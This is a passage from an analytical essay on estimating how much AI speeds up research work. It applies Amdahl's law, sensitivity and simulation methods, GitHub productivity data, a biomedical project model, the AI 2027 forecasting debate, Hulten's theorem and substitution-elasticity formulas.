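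This problem is worse in published success stories. Anthropic describes an upgrade that was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude traced the crashes to one obscure debugging setting in about two hours, when the work would normally have taken two to three days. With eight-hour days, that is a speedup of 8 to 12 times. The example shows what can happen with a hard bug, but it is weak evidence about the average one, because the company picked it to show how capable the model had become.

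The average speedup for an activity should also include failed attempts. Anthropic reports that in May 2026, Claude Code succeeded without needing correction in 76 percent of its staff's sessions on the most open-ended problems, as judged by another Claude model. Suppose a researcher tries AI on four tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. Three succeed and take an hour each. The fourth attempt fails after an hour, and the researcher then does the task by hand. The four tasks take 14 hours instead of 40, a speedup of 2.9, although each successful task was ten times faster.

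A laboratory can avoid most of this by choosing the tasks first. If researchers list their upcoming debugging jobs before deciding how to do them, as METR's programmers did with their tasks, a random sample from the list will include jobs they later do by hand. They can record how long each job takes and, for those where they used AI, estimate how long the job would have taken without it. Those estimates may still be wrong, but they will cover the whole activity.

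### Review, analysis and the rest of the week

AI can make one activity faster by adding work to another. Anthropic found that human code review became a bottleneck as its staff produced more code. Suppose a code change used to take its author ten hours and its reviewer one. With AI it takes the author two hours, but the reviewer also needs two, because the author knows the code less well and can explain less of it. The author is five times faster, but the total time falls only from 11 hours to four, a speedup of 2.75. A study that records only authors' time will miss the reviewer's extra hour. The estimate has to include that hour, either in the speedup for coding or as a speedup below 1 for review.

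Checking can take up much of the time saved on writing too. The Mythos Preview system card describes an Anthropic employee who asked the model for a technical tutorial. The employee found four factual errors during the session, and was still finding them after twice asking the model to check its facts. Anthropic was looking for failures when it picked this case, so it is no more typical than the crashing jobs. But a researcher who counts only the time the model takes to generate a document, and not the time spent checking it, will get a task speedup that is far too high.

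Results from research tasks set for AI agents don't directly show how much an activity speeds up for researchers. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview made a program that trains a small model run about 52 times faster, but this is the program's speedup, not the researcher's. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the same program four times faster, but doesn't estimate how long a person would need to make it 52 times faster. In a separate project on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, two researchers closed about 23 percent of a performance gap in roughly a week, and Claude agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined running time. We can't calculate a task speedup from these figures either, because the two groups reached different results and an hour of an agent's running time isn't equivalent to an hour of a researcher's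 work.

For reading, analysis and planning, a laboratory has to measure its own speedups or use a range. A value of 1 is a sensible low end for any activity in which AI hasn't clearly saved time. The median answer of 3 to METR's question about speed could serve as a high end for desk work with the tools of early 2026, since it is self-reported and covers tasks that people chose knowing they had AI. Newer models may well exceed it. The speedup for meetings is probably close to 1, unless faster work elsewhere makes some of them unnecessary.

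## Calculating the overall speedup and testing its sensitivity

Once every activity has a time share and a task speedup, calculating the overall speedup takes a few lines of arithmetic. Judging how far to trust the result takes more work, because errors in some inputs can halve it while errors in others barely change it.

### An invented week

The researcher in this example works 40 hours a week. All the numbers are invented, but the shares fall within the ranges surveys have found. The researcher does no data work because colleagues prepared the dataset. "Waiting" means hours in which the researcher can do nothing useful until a run finishes.

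| Activity | Time share before AI | Hours before AI | Task speedup | Hours with AI | Time share with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 30% | 12 | 5 | 2.4 | 11% |
| Debugging | 20% | 8 | 3 | 2.7 | 12% |
| Waiting for runs | 15% | 6 | 1 | 6 | 27% |
| Analysis | 15% | 6 | 1.5 | 4 | 18% |
| Reading | 5% | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5% |
| Meetings | 15% | 6 | 1 | 6 | 27% |
| Total | 100% | 40 | | 22.1 | 100% |

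The same work now takes 22.1 hours, so the overall speedup is 40/22.1 = 1.81. With shares in place of hours, the calculation is:

*S* = 1 / (0.30/5 + 0.20/3 + 0.15/1 + 0.15/1.5 + 0.05/2 + 0.15/1) = 1/0.552 = 1.81

This is a speedup in working hours, which can differ from the speedup in calendar time.

Better coding tools can't raise the overall speedup much further. Coding and debugging now take only about five hours, so an AI that did both instantly would cut the week to 17 hours, for an overall speedup of 40/17 = 2.35. If analysis and reading also took no time, the researcher would still have 12 hours of waiting and meetings, which would limit the speedup to 40/12 = 3.33.

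Doubling the speedup on an activity saves half the hours it still takes. Raising the coding speedup from 5 to 10 saves 1.2 hours and increases the overall speedup to 1.92. Raising the analysis speedup from 1.5 to 3 saves 2 hours and increases the overall speedup to 1.99, even though analysis used to take half as long as coding. Halving the wait for runs saves 3 hours and increases it to 2.10. If the researcher did other useful work during all six hours of waiting, the overall speedup would be 2.49, which is higher than if coding and debugging were instant.

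By the same reasoning, the assumption that deserves the most careful checking is that the researcher does nothing else while waiting, since it can change the result by more than a third. It is much harder to establish whether AI makes coding 5 or 10 times faster, and the difference changes the result by only 6 percent.

AI can also create work that belongs to none of the old activities. Wang (2026), in *Between Spark and Silicon*, applies Amdahl's law to the design of computer chips and adds a term *h* for this overhead, measured as a fraction of the original time:

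*S* = 1 / (*h* + Σ(*p*/*s*))

If the researcher spends two hours a week setting up agents and maintaining their instructions, *h* is 2/40 = 0.05, and the overall speedup falls from 1.81 to 1.66. *h* excludes time spent prompting and checking for a particular task, because the task speedup already includes it.

### How much depends on the unaccelerated share

Waiting and meetings are not accelerated and together take up 30 percent of researchers' time. The next table varies this unaccelerated share, *u*, and applies the same task speedup, *s*, to all other work, so the overall speedup is *S* = 1/(*u* + (1 − *u*)/*s*).

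| Unaccelerated share | Other work 3 times faster | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | No time at all (ceiling) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 20% | 2.1 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 10% | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 5% | 2.7 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 1% | 2.9 | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

If tools make the other work three times faster, uncertainty about whether *u* is 5 or 10 percent has little effect on the estimated overall speedup, which is 2.5 to 2.7. If they make it a hundred times faster, the estimate ranges from 9 to 17 with the same uncertainty.

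Calculus gives the size of the effect. The denominator, *u* + (1 − *u*)/*s*, is the time the work takes with AI as a fraction of the original time. Moving a small amount of work, Δ, from the accelerated part to the unaccelerated part adds Δ to this time and removes Δ/*s*, so the time grows by Δ(1 − 1/*s*). Since *S* is 1 divided by the time, and the derivative of 1/*T* is −1/*T*², or −*S*², the rate of change is:

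d*S*/d*u* = −*S*²(1 − 1/*s*)

Because the sensitivity is proportional to *S*², small changes in *u* have a larger effect when the overall speedup is high. When the other work is 10 times faster, 1 − 1/*s* is 0.9. At *u* = 30 percent, *S*² is 7.3, and one more percentage point of unaccelerated work lowers the overall speedup by about 0.07. The same increase lowers the speedup by about 0.25 at *u* = 10 percent and about 0.76 at *u* = 1 percent.

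A small error in *u*, the share of the work that AI doesn't speed up, matters most when automation is nearly complete. Suppose a project used to take 100 weeks, and AI makes the work it helps with 10 times faster. If *u* is one percentage point higher than estimated, one week of the original work takes 1 week instead of 0.1, which adds 0.9 weeks to the project. At *u* = 30 percent the project takes 37 weeks, so the extra 0.9 weeks adds 2.4 percent. At *u* = 1 percent it takes only 10.9 weeks, so the same 0.9 weeks adds 8.3 percent.

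Time studies are poorly suited to measuring such small shares. Suppose researchers are doing something AI can't speed up at 9 out of 900 random prompts. The best estimate of *u* is then 1 percent, which gives a ceiling of 100, but the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 1.9 percent, which gives a ceiling between roughly 50 and 220. Mislabeled time can cause errors as large. Five minutes of conversation is about 1 percent of an eight-hour day, and if a diary records it as coding every day, the ceiling could look like 100 when it is 50.

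### Carrying the uncertainty through

The simplest way to show uncertainty is to calculate the overall speedup several times with different inputs. Wang does this for a reusable block of digital circuitry, with invented shares of 25 percent for specification and design, 55 percent for verification and debugging, and 20 percent for integration and physical checks, plus 5 percent overhead. A conservative set of task speedups (2, 1.3 and 1.05) gives an overall speedup of 1.27. A central set (4, 2 and 1.25) gives 1.83, and a stretch set (8, 4 and 1.75) gives 3.00. Wang warns that this range is not a confidence interval. The calculation gives the speedup under each set of assumptions but doesn't estimate how likely any set is.

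Suppose the researcher in the invented week is 90 percent sure of each of these task speedup ranges: 2.5 to 10 for coding, 1.5 to 6 for debugging, 1 to 2.25 for analysis and 1 to 4 for reading. Waiting and meetings stay at 1. If every speedup is at the low end of its range, the week takes 30.1 hours and the overall speedup is 1.33. If every speedup is at the high end, the week takes 17.7 hours and the overall speedup is 2.26.

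If the errors in the four estimates are independent, they are unlikely to all be in the same direction. A simulation accounts for this by drawing a random speedup for each activity from a distribution that fits its range, calculating *S*, and repeating the process several thousand times. A lognormal distribution suits speedups because a value is as likely to fall below half the central value as above twice it. With independent errors, 90 percent of the results for this week fall between about 1.5 and 2.0.

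But the errors may not be independent, since a researcher who overrates AI's help with coding probably overrates its help with debugging too. If all the errors move together, the simulation gives the full range from 1.33 to 2.26 again. The wider range is safer to report when the speedups come from one person's impressions.

Time shares need different treatment because they have to add up to 100 percent. Suppose coding took 40 percent of the week instead of 30. If the extra 10 points come equally from waiting and meetings, the overall speedup rises from 1.81 to 2.12, but if they come from debugging, it rises only to 1.86. A laboratory with records from many researchers can avoid guessing which shares shrink by drawing researchers' complete records at random, with replacement, and recalculating the average shares each time. This keeps each person's shares together, so the averages still add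 up to 100 percent.

A simulation can't make up for weak inputs. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, used a simulation for AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research within a few years. One input was how long people without AI help would need to get from an AI that can do all the coding in AI research to one that can do all the research. They gave a 15 percent chance that this would take no time, and otherwise used a lognormal distribution with a median of 4 years and an 80 percent range of 1.5 to 10 years. They later added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment. Even with the coding AI's arrival fixed at March 2027, their 80 percent range for the arrival of superintelligence ran from June 2027 to after 2100.

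### Averaging across researchers

Researchers at a company have different unaccelerated shares, so averaging their speedups can be misleading. Suppose two researchers each work 40 hours a week, with unaccelerated shares of 20 and 60 percent. Their maximum speedups are 5 and 1.67, which average 3.33. But their average unaccelerated share is 40 percent, which gives a maximum speedup of 2.5.

At the ceiling, the two researchers' old work takes 8 and 24 hours, a total of 32 instead of 80, so the speedup measured in the hours the company needs is 2.5. The average of their individual speedups, 3.33, applies only if both can fill the hours they save with equally valuable work. If they are working on two halves of one project and can't share tasks, the project takes 24 hours instead of 40, a speedup of 1.67.

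A better way to estimate the speedup of a company's labor is therefore to add up everyone's hours before AI and with AI, then divide the first total by the second. Reporting how individuals differ is still useful because an average can hide a group that AI barely helps.

Averages of percentage gains have a similar problem. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub. It gives the example of one programmer who goes from 1 commit (a saved set of changes) a week to 2, and another who goes from 100 to 110. Their average gain is 55 percent, but their combined total rises only about 11 percent, from 101 to 112.

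Their data show the same pattern. After programmers adopted agents that work alongside them, commits rose by 217 percent among the least active quarter of programmers, who had averaged 0.4 a week, and by 62 percent among the most active quarter, who had averaged about 21. The gain for the average programmer was 109 percent. Weighting the four groups by their earlier output gives a gain of roughly 70 percent, which is closer to what an employer of all of them would see.

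### A three-year biomedical project

*What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) applies the same arithmetic to a hypothetical 36-month project, about the length of a PhD. Cognitive work such as reading, designing experiments and writing takes 24 months, and laboratory work takes 12. Three of the laboratory months are fixed, because cells and animals grow at their own pace. The new duration is the compressible time divided by its speedup, plus the fixed time.

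They took their speedups from 20 figures in 16 publications. These figures clustered at low and very high values. For current AI, they chose a speedup of 2 for both cognitive and laboratory work. For a much more advanced AI, they chose 100 for cognitive work and 25 for laboratory work.

| | Laboratory work as before | 2 times faster | 25 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive work as before | 1 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
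| 2 times faster | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 100 times faster | 3 | 4.7 | 10 |

With the advanced AI, the project takes 3.6 months. The fixed three months rise from 8 percent of the project's length to 83 percent. The overall speedup of 10 is close to the ceiling of 12, so speeding up cognitive work 1,000 times instead of 100 would make little difference.

The length of the fixed period affects the overall speedup much more with the advanced AI than with current AI. If six months were fixed instead of three, the speedup would fall from 1.8 to 1.7 with current AI and from 10 to 5.6 with the advanced AI. A fixed period of six months is plausible. Hebenstreit and colleagues surveyed eight senior biomedical researchers about projects they had led. One pointed out that measuring an effect three months after a treatment takes three months, and another had needed blood samples from 200 people.

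The example probably leaves out some fixed time, because it treats publication as cognitive work when much of it is waiting. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite an average of 199 days between preprint and journal publication, and a study in which peer review took 17 weeks although each reviewer spent about six hours per round. If the project isn't finished until a journal publishes it, and those 199 days can't be shortened, the advanced AI gives an overall speedup of about 3.6.

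The survey supports the time shares better than the speedups. The eight researchers' projects averaged 72 months, twice as long as the example project, but cognitive work made up 73 percent of that time, close to the example's 67 percent. Nearly all the researchers thought the advanced speedups were too high for designing experiments, running them and generating hypotheses. Eight people's views of tools that don't exist yet are weak evidence, but some of the published speedups are weak evidence too. One of the highest, 75 to 300 times, comes from comparing the 8 minutes a program took to write an encyclopedia-style article with the 10 to 40 hours that human editors report.

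### Code written and software shipped

Demirer and colleagues measured how programmers' output changed after they adopted AI tools, whereas the biomedical estimate predicts an overall result from assumed shares and speedups. They combined GitHub's public records with Microsoft's data on who used which AI tools, and matched each programmer who adopted a tool with a similarly active programmer from a year earlier. The table shows how much output had risen 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. Autocomplete suggests code as the programmer types, while interactive agents such as Claude Code edit files and run programs under the programmer's supervision.

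| Output per week | Autocomplete | Interactive agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases (published versions of the software) | +10% | +20% |

Adding the gains from autocomplete, interactive agents and agents that work alone gives 180 percent more commits, but only 50 percent more projects and 30 percent more releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the later stages, where people still have to review code, combine it and decide what to release.

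They also checked whether people adopt new tools when they are about to be busy. Programmers who subscribed to GitHub Pro, a paid plan without AI, showed a burst of activity but no lasting gain in commits. Those who adopted Docker, a tool for packaging software, had a lasting gain of about 23 percent. The effect of AI on commits is much larger than either. The 20 percent gain in releases is less certain because it builds up slowly after adoption and varies by tool, from 29 percent for Claude Code to almost nothing for the other two.

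A June 2026 blog post, also titled *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, translates the results into Amdahl's law. It treats the rise in commits as the task speedup and the rise in releases as the overall speedup, and solves for the share of work that AI accelerates:

*p* = (1 − 1/*S*) / (1 − 1/*s*)

For autocomplete, *s* is 1.36 and *S* is 1.10, so *p* is 35 percent. The same calculation gives 32 percent for interactive agents and 36 percent for all the tools together. If *p* is 35 percent, the maximum overall speedup is 1/0.65 = 1.54, so no improvement in writing code could raise releases by more than 54 percent.

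A serious problem with this translation is that Amdahl's law assumes a fixed list of work, in which twice as many releases would need exactly twice as many commits. Here commits rose 2.8-fold and releases 1.3-fold, so each release now involves about twice as many commits. The rise in commits is therefore a change in output, not a task speedup. The answer also depends on which output stands in for the task. For interactive agents, *p* is 19 percent using lines of code and 43 percent using pull requests.

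The near-constant 35 percent is also less striking than it looks. Agents that work alone can't publish a release, so Demirer and colleagues count their effect on releases as zero. The 36 percent for all the tools together is therefore based on a rise in commits that includes these agents' work, but a rise in releases that excludes anything they may have contributed.

A better test is to predict the rise in releases from time shares measured separately. Meyer and colleagues recorded developers spending 23 to 35 percent of their working time on coding and debugging. If AI made that work three times faster and changed nothing else, Amdahl's law would give an overall speedup of 1.18 to 1.30. Releases rose by 20 to 30 percent, which is consistent with that estimate. But the threefold speedup is a guess, the two studies cover different people, and nobody knows whether the releases are as good or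 as large as before.

Demirer and colleagues fit their own model, in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. Their estimates imply that even unlimited lines of code would raise releases by only about 9 percent. This is far below the 54 percent ceiling, mainly because their model holds effort at every later stage fixed, while Amdahl's law lets people move the hours they save on coding to review and releases. Their model also allows some substitution between kinds of work, which Amdahl's law does not.

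None of these ceilings is permanent. Interactive agents raised the number of files, commits and pull requests by much more than the model predicts from lines of code alone, which suggests that they also help with later stages. The data end in December 2025, and newer agents probably do more of the reviewing and combining. MIT Sloan reports that Demirer advises companies to "look at where people are spending too much of their time". In the invented week, that would now be meetings and waiting for runs.

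Even releases are an imperfect measure of final output. Across four large marketplaces for apps and other software, the number of new releases rose overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any marketplace.

### Is AI 2027 a bet against Amdahl's law?

AI 2027 forecasts speedups far above any in these examples. Kokotajlo and Lifland define an "AI R&D progress multiplier" as the number of weeks it would take without AI help to make the same progress in AI software as one week with it. They estimate this multiplier at four milestones. If it behaved like an overall speedup under Amdahl's law, each value would limit the share of work that AI could leave unaccelerated.

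| Milestone | Multiplier | Largest possible unaccelerated share | In a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 20% | 8 hours |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 4% | 96 minutes |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 0.4% | 10 minutes |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | 0.05% | 72 seconds |

The comparison is loose, because the multiplier also counts better choices of experiment, which Amdahl's law leaves out. But it explains the objection in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, an April 2025 post arguing that such speedups are possible only if AI accelerates nearly every detail of the work. Besides running experiments, people developing a model collect and clean data, design evaluations, manage large training runs and test for safety, and some of these tasks will be harder to automate than others.

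In the discussion below the post, the author gave an example with 200 activities, each taking at least 0.1 percent of the work. Suppose AI is vastly better than people at 150 of them, moderately better at 40, and little or no help with the last 10. Those 10 take at least 1 percent of the work, so progress can be at most 100 times faster.

AI 2027 had already answered one version of this objection. If AI chose much better experiments, progress could more than double even if AI did nothing to speed up the half of researchers' time that goes to implementing experiments, although saving time alone could at most double it. The post's author accepted that better choices can make up for slow implementation, but doubted that AI could work around every bottleneck this way. Choosing experiments well is also an advanced skill, which AI may acquire after it learns to implement them.

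Ryan Greenblatt gave the main reply, arguing that each milestone refers to the weakest capability that would otherwise hold research back. Kokotajlo and Lifland define a superhuman AI researcher as a system that can do the best human researcher's job 30 times faster, with 30 times as many copies as the company has researchers. If part of the job still needed a person and slowed everything down, the system would not meet the definition. In the example with 200 activities, AI would therefore do the last 10 at least as well as people and 30 times faster. One percent of the work would then limit the overall speedup to 3,000 times instead of 100.

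A follow-up post, *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, accepted this and withdrew the claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress once each milestone had been reached. The original post had read "AI researcher" as a job title, but the term was meant to cover nearly everything people do to improve models. The follow-up suggested that, with this broader meaning, the milestones might take longer to reach.

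So the reply succeeds, but the difficulty is now when the milestone will be reached rather than how large the speedup will be. A definition can set the unaccelerated share of human work to zero, but each activity it includes is another thing the AI must learn to do before it meets the definition. It is also unsettled which activities the definition includes. Lifland said that the multiplier was meant to cover everything researchers and engineers at AI companies do to improve AI's research abilities, but was inclined to treat data collection separately. If people still have to collect some of the data, a multiplier of 250 for the rest of the work would not make the whole process 250 times faster.

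The definition also leaves limits outside human work, such as the length of training runs. If the 15 percent of the invented week spent waiting for runs could not shrink, it alone would limit the overall speedup to 6.7. One commenter who defended the large multipliers agreed that computing power could be a very important bottleneck, but thought better judgment might make each experiment more than 100 times as useful.

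Amdahl's law applies most directly to the superhuman coder, which by definition automates only part of the work. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that it would make coding about 100 times faster but overall progress only 5 times faster, because waiting for experiments, discussing them and analyzing the results would become the bottlenecks. Under Amdahl's law, a hundredfold coding speedup would give an overall speedup of 5 only if coding took 81 percent of the original time. If coding took half the time, the overall speedup would be 1.98. To reach 5, they also count other gains, including more freedom to change priorities. Companies now run several projects at once, partly so that one team's experiments can use the processors while another team writes code. Amdahl's law doesn't capture gains from changing this arrangement, because it assumes that the list of work stays the same.

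*AI Futures Model* (2025), AI Futures Project's successor to the AI 2027 forecasts, predicts full automation of coding about three to five years later than those forecasts did, largely because it assumes smaller speedups from partial automation. Amdahl's objection is strongest before full automation, because people still do some of the work.

The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) models the automated share of coding tasks as an S-shaped curve that levels off above 100 percent, so coding reaches full automation at a definite date. The forecasters chose this because a curve that leveled off at exactly 100 percent would always leave some important coding tasks that people do better, which they consider unrealistic. If people still had to do tasks that took even 1 percent of the original coding time, coding could never become more than 100 times faster.

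## The difference between time share and contribution to progress

Amdahl's law gives an hour spent choosing a research question the same weight as an hour spent fixing a bug. Equal weighting works for calculating how long a given list of tasks will take, but it can give a badly wrong estimate of how much research a laboratory will produce, because a few hours of thought can determine whether the next two months of work are worth doing.

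### Choosing what to work on

Suppose a researcher's projects each last ten weeks, including half a week to choose the idea. If one idea in five leads to an improvement, the researcher finds one every 50 weeks on average. If AI made the choice instant but no better, each project would last 9.5 weeks, and Amdahl's law would correctly give an overall speedup of 1.05.

Suppose instead that AI improves the choice, so that two ideas in five succeed, while choosing still takes half a week. Amdahl's law gives an overall speedup of 1 because no activity has become faster, but the researcher now finds an improvement every 25 weeks instead of every 50. If choosing well takes a week and a half, a project lasts 11 weeks and *S* falls to 0.91. That would indicate a slowdown, although the researcher still finds an improvement every 27.5 weeks.

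A simple correction is to multiply *S* by the factor by which the success rate changes. The researcher in the invented week had a speedup of 1.81, so doubling the success rate would raise it to 3.6. But if faster coding leads the researcher to test ideas with less thought, and only one in eight succeeds instead of one in five, the corrected speedup falls to 1.81 × 0.625 = 1.13. This treats all successes as equally valuable, which they are not, but it is better than ignoring the choice of which ideas to test.

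Most of the researchers Owen interviewed thought that choosing hypotheses mattered more to progress than the share of time they spent on it would suggest. AI may so far have changed this part of research less than it has changed coding. Kwa quotes Anthropic's statement from April 2026 that its acceleration was "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment". The statement was about Claude Mythos Preview and may not hold for later models.

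Measuring whether AI improves the choice is much harder than timing work. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark compares models' judgments of 92 pairs of research proposals with those of human researchers. For 50 of the pairs, another researcher had scored both proposals, and agreed with the benchmark's answer only 83 percent of the time. Agreement with human researchers also doesn't show which proposal would have led to the better result, and the success rate depends on that.

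### Hulten's theorem

An activity can be vital to a project and still deserve a weight no larger than its share of the time. The reason comes from *Growth Accounting with Intermediate Inputs* (Hulten, 1978), which shows how productivity gains in separate industries add up to a gain for a country's whole economy. The total is a weighted sum, in which each industry's weight is its sales divided by the value of everything the economy produces for final use. The weights can add up to more than 1 because better steelmaking also lets carmakers produce more.

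For a researcher, working time takes the place of sales. If the researcher divides their time well, a small speedup in one activity raises output by that activity's share of working time multiplied by the speedup. If debugging takes 20 percent of the week, making it 5 percent faster raises output by 1 percent.

Eight hours of debugging in a 40-hour week now take about 7.6 hours, which frees roughly 1 percent of the week. The researcher can use that time to do 1 percent more of everything. Spending it all on one activity would be almost no better, because in a well-planned week the last hour of each activity adds about as much to progress as the last hour of any other. Otherwise, the researcher would already have moved time between them. Mukoyama (2021), in *Hulten's Theorem*, gives a short proof that relies on the same point, which mathematicians call the envelope theorem.

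How easily the activities can replace each other hardly matters when the speedup is small. Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, calculates that if half of someone's work becomes 10 percent faster, output rises by 4.8 percent when no activity can make up for another and by 5.0 percent when they replace each other fairly easily.

The theorem also explains why choosing an idea can matter so much yet take so little time. The researcher stops after half a week because more deliberation would add less than starting the experiment, so faster deliberation is worth only about 5 percent. Better judgment can be worth far more, because the researcher could not have doubled the success rate by thinking for longer. A gain in quality is equivalent to a speedup only if the researcher could have reached the same quality with more unaided work.

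### Where the theorem breaks down

Hulten's theorem holds exactly only for very small changes. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, compare Walmart with electricity production. Each has sales of roughly 4 percent of American output, so the theorem predicts that the same loss of productivity in either would reduce total output by the same amount. This is true of a tiny loss, but a large loss would be much worse in electricity, since shoppers can go to another store but most businesses can't run without power. Baqaee and Farhi estimate that the oil shocks of the 1970s reduced world output by 0.61 percent, compared with the 0.23 percent that the theorem gives.

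Large improvements, by contrast, help less than the theorem predicts when nothing can replace the activity being sped up, because the other work soon limits output. If such an activity takes 10 percent of the week, doubling its speed raises output by 5.3 percent, while halving it cuts output by 9.1 percent.

People who apply Hulten's theorem to a large speedup usually treat it as a series of small ones and hold the time share constant. The gain is then *p* × ln *s*, where ln is the natural logarithm. Doubling the speed of work that takes up 10 percent of the week gives a gain of about 7 percent. But the time share may change. If debugging becomes five times faster and the researcher does no more of it, it soon takes so little time that further speedups save very little. Baqaee and Farhi show that time shares stay constant only in a special case called Cobb-Douglas. Cunningham and Whitfill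 describe this case in terms of demand, with people doing 1 percent more of a task when it takes 1 percent less time.

The theorem also requires people to divide their time well. Hulten assumed a competitive economy, in which prices direct workers and materials to where they are worth most. A laboratory has no such prices for its researchers' time, and it may reward visible output such as merged code. Suppose its researchers have neglected planning so much that an hour of it is worth three hours of their usual work, and faster coding frees two hours of their 40-hour week. Output rises by 5 percent if they spend those two hours on their usual work, by 15 percent if they spend them on planning, and not at all if they spend them on charts that nobody uses.

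Finally, AI can change the quality of the work as well as its speed. An analysis that takes half as long counts as a task speedup of 2, but if it overlooks a flaw, the researcher may have to repeat the whole experiment. AI can also improve the work, for example by reading all 10,000 of a model's answers when the researcher used to look at 50. As with a Cadillac task, the benefit is real but smaller than you would expect from the weeks it would take to read them all by hand.

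### A formula for rigid and flexible work

Economists describe how easily one kind of work replaces another with a number called the elasticity of substitution, *σ* (sigma). When an activity becomes 1 percent faster relative to the others, people do *σ* percent more of it relative to the others. At *σ* = 0 they keep everything in fixed proportions. With *σ* in the calculation, the overall speedup is:

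*S* = (Σ *p*·*s*^(*σ*−1))^(1/(*σ*−1))

The formula raises each task speedup to the power *σ* − 1, averages the results weighted by time shares from before AI, and then raises that average to the power 1/(*σ* − 1) to undo the first step.

Cunningham derives the formula for two activities, and the same steps work for any number. The value of the work is (Σ *a*·*x*^((*σ*−1)/*σ*))^(*σ*/(*σ*−1)), where *x* is how much of each activity people do and *a* is its importance. Let *A* be how much of an activity they do in an hour. If they divide their time to maximize this value, they spend time on each activity in proportion to *a*^*σ* · *A*^(*σ*−1). The value they produce per hour is the sum of these terms, raised to the power 1/(*σ* − 1).

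Each activity's term therefore makes up a fraction *p* of the sum before AI, where *p* is its time share. AI multiplies *A* by *s*, which multiplies the term by *s*^(*σ*−1). Dividing the new value by the old one gives the formula. The importance *a* drops out because people who divide their time well already take it into account. This justifies using hours as weights only if people divide their time well.

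Amdahl's law is the case *σ* = 0. The power *σ* − 1 is then −1, and the formula becomes 1/Σ(*p*/*s*).

At *σ* = 1 the power is zero and the formula would divide by zero, so its value is taken as the limit as *σ* approaches 1. For a small power *e*, *s*^*e* is close to 1 + *e* ln *s*. The average is then about 1 + *e* Σ(*p* ln *s*), and raising it to the power 1/*e* gives the exponential of Σ(*p* ln *s*) in the limit. This is the product of each *s* raised to its *p*, which is the Cobb-Douglas form. METR's square-root rule for documents and pull requests was an example with equal time shares.

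As *σ* grows without limit, people move all their time to whichever activity AI speeds up most, and *S* approaches the largest single speedup. The table shows Cunningham's results for a fivefold speedup on 10 percent of the work and the same calculation for the invented week.

| *σ* | Kind of average | Gain from a fivefold speedup on 10% of time | Overall speedup in the invented week |
|---|---|---|---|
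| 0 | Harmonic (Amdahl's law) | 8.7% | 1.81 |
| 0.5 | Between harmonic and geometric | 12.0% | 2.00 |
| 1 | Geometric (Cobb-Douglas) | 17.5% | 2.22 |
| 2 | Ordinary | 40% | 2.73 |
| Without limit | Largest speedup | 400% | 5 |

People sometimes estimate the gain by multiplying the time share by the percentage increase in speed. For a fivefold speedup on 10 percent of the work, that is 10 percent of 400 percent, or 40 percent. This is the result for *σ* = 2, so the shortcut relies on a strong, unstated assumption about flexibility.

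### Time shares from before and after AI

The formula needs time shares from before AI. If the 10 percent in Cunningham's calculation is the activity's share now, the gain falls as *σ* rises instead of growing. It is 40 percent at *σ* = 0, unchanged at 17.5 percent at *σ* = 1, and 8.7 percent at *σ* = 2.

The reversal comes from the activity's share of time before the speedup. With strict bottlenecks, an activity that takes 10 percent of the time after becoming five times faster must have taken 36 percent before, so speeding it up saved a lot of work. At *σ* = 2, it took only 2 percent before. People now do much more of it because it is faster, and they can't have needed it badly when it was slow.

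In general, if *q* is an activity's present time share, the overall speedup is:

*S* = (Σ *q*·*s*^(1−*σ*))^(1/(1−*σ*))

This is the original formula with 2 − *σ* in place of *σ*, so the results for *σ* = 0 and *σ* = 2 swap. It matters when a laboratory recorded its time shares unless *σ* = 1, in which case the shares haven't changed.

A laboratory that has both sets of shares can work out *σ*. If AI speeds up one activity and leaves the rest alone, then:

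*σ* = 1 + ln[(*q*/(1 − *q*)) / (*p*/(1 − *p*))] / ln *s*

Here are the results for a laboratory where coding took 30 percent of the time before AI and became five times faster.

| Coding's time share now | *σ* | Overall speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0 | 1.32 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 1.49 |
| 30% | 1 | 1.62 |
| 50% | 1.53 | 1.90 |

The method needs a good estimate of the task speedup. If coding rose from 30 to 50 percent of researchers' time and had actually become ten times faster, *σ* would be 1.37 and the overall speedup 2.50 instead of 1.90. The method also attributes the whole change in time shares to AI. If the company hired more engineers, or if people code more because they enjoy it, *σ* will come out too high.

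A single value of *σ* may not describe a very large change. Cunningham gives the example of a machine that turns lead into gold and cuts the price of gold by 99 percent. Someone who bought no gold before seems to gain nothing. But once gold is cheap enough, people start using it in place of steel and bronze. If that person now spends 1 percent of their income on gold, buying the same things at the old price would take about twice their income, so they seem to have become twice as rich. Neither figure is right, and a value of *σ* estimated at the old price would not have predicted the switch from steel to gold.

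Cunningham suggests measuring how people's choices change as a task gets faster, instead of assuming a single value of *σ*. A laboratory could add a delay to each use of AI, such as five minutes of filling in CAPTCHAs, and record which uses people give up. Tasks they abandon to avoid the delay were worth little more than the time they already took with AI, however long they would have taken by hand. More simply, the laboratory could ask people which of their tasks they would still have chosen without AI.

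### Tamkin and McCrory's estimate for the whole economy

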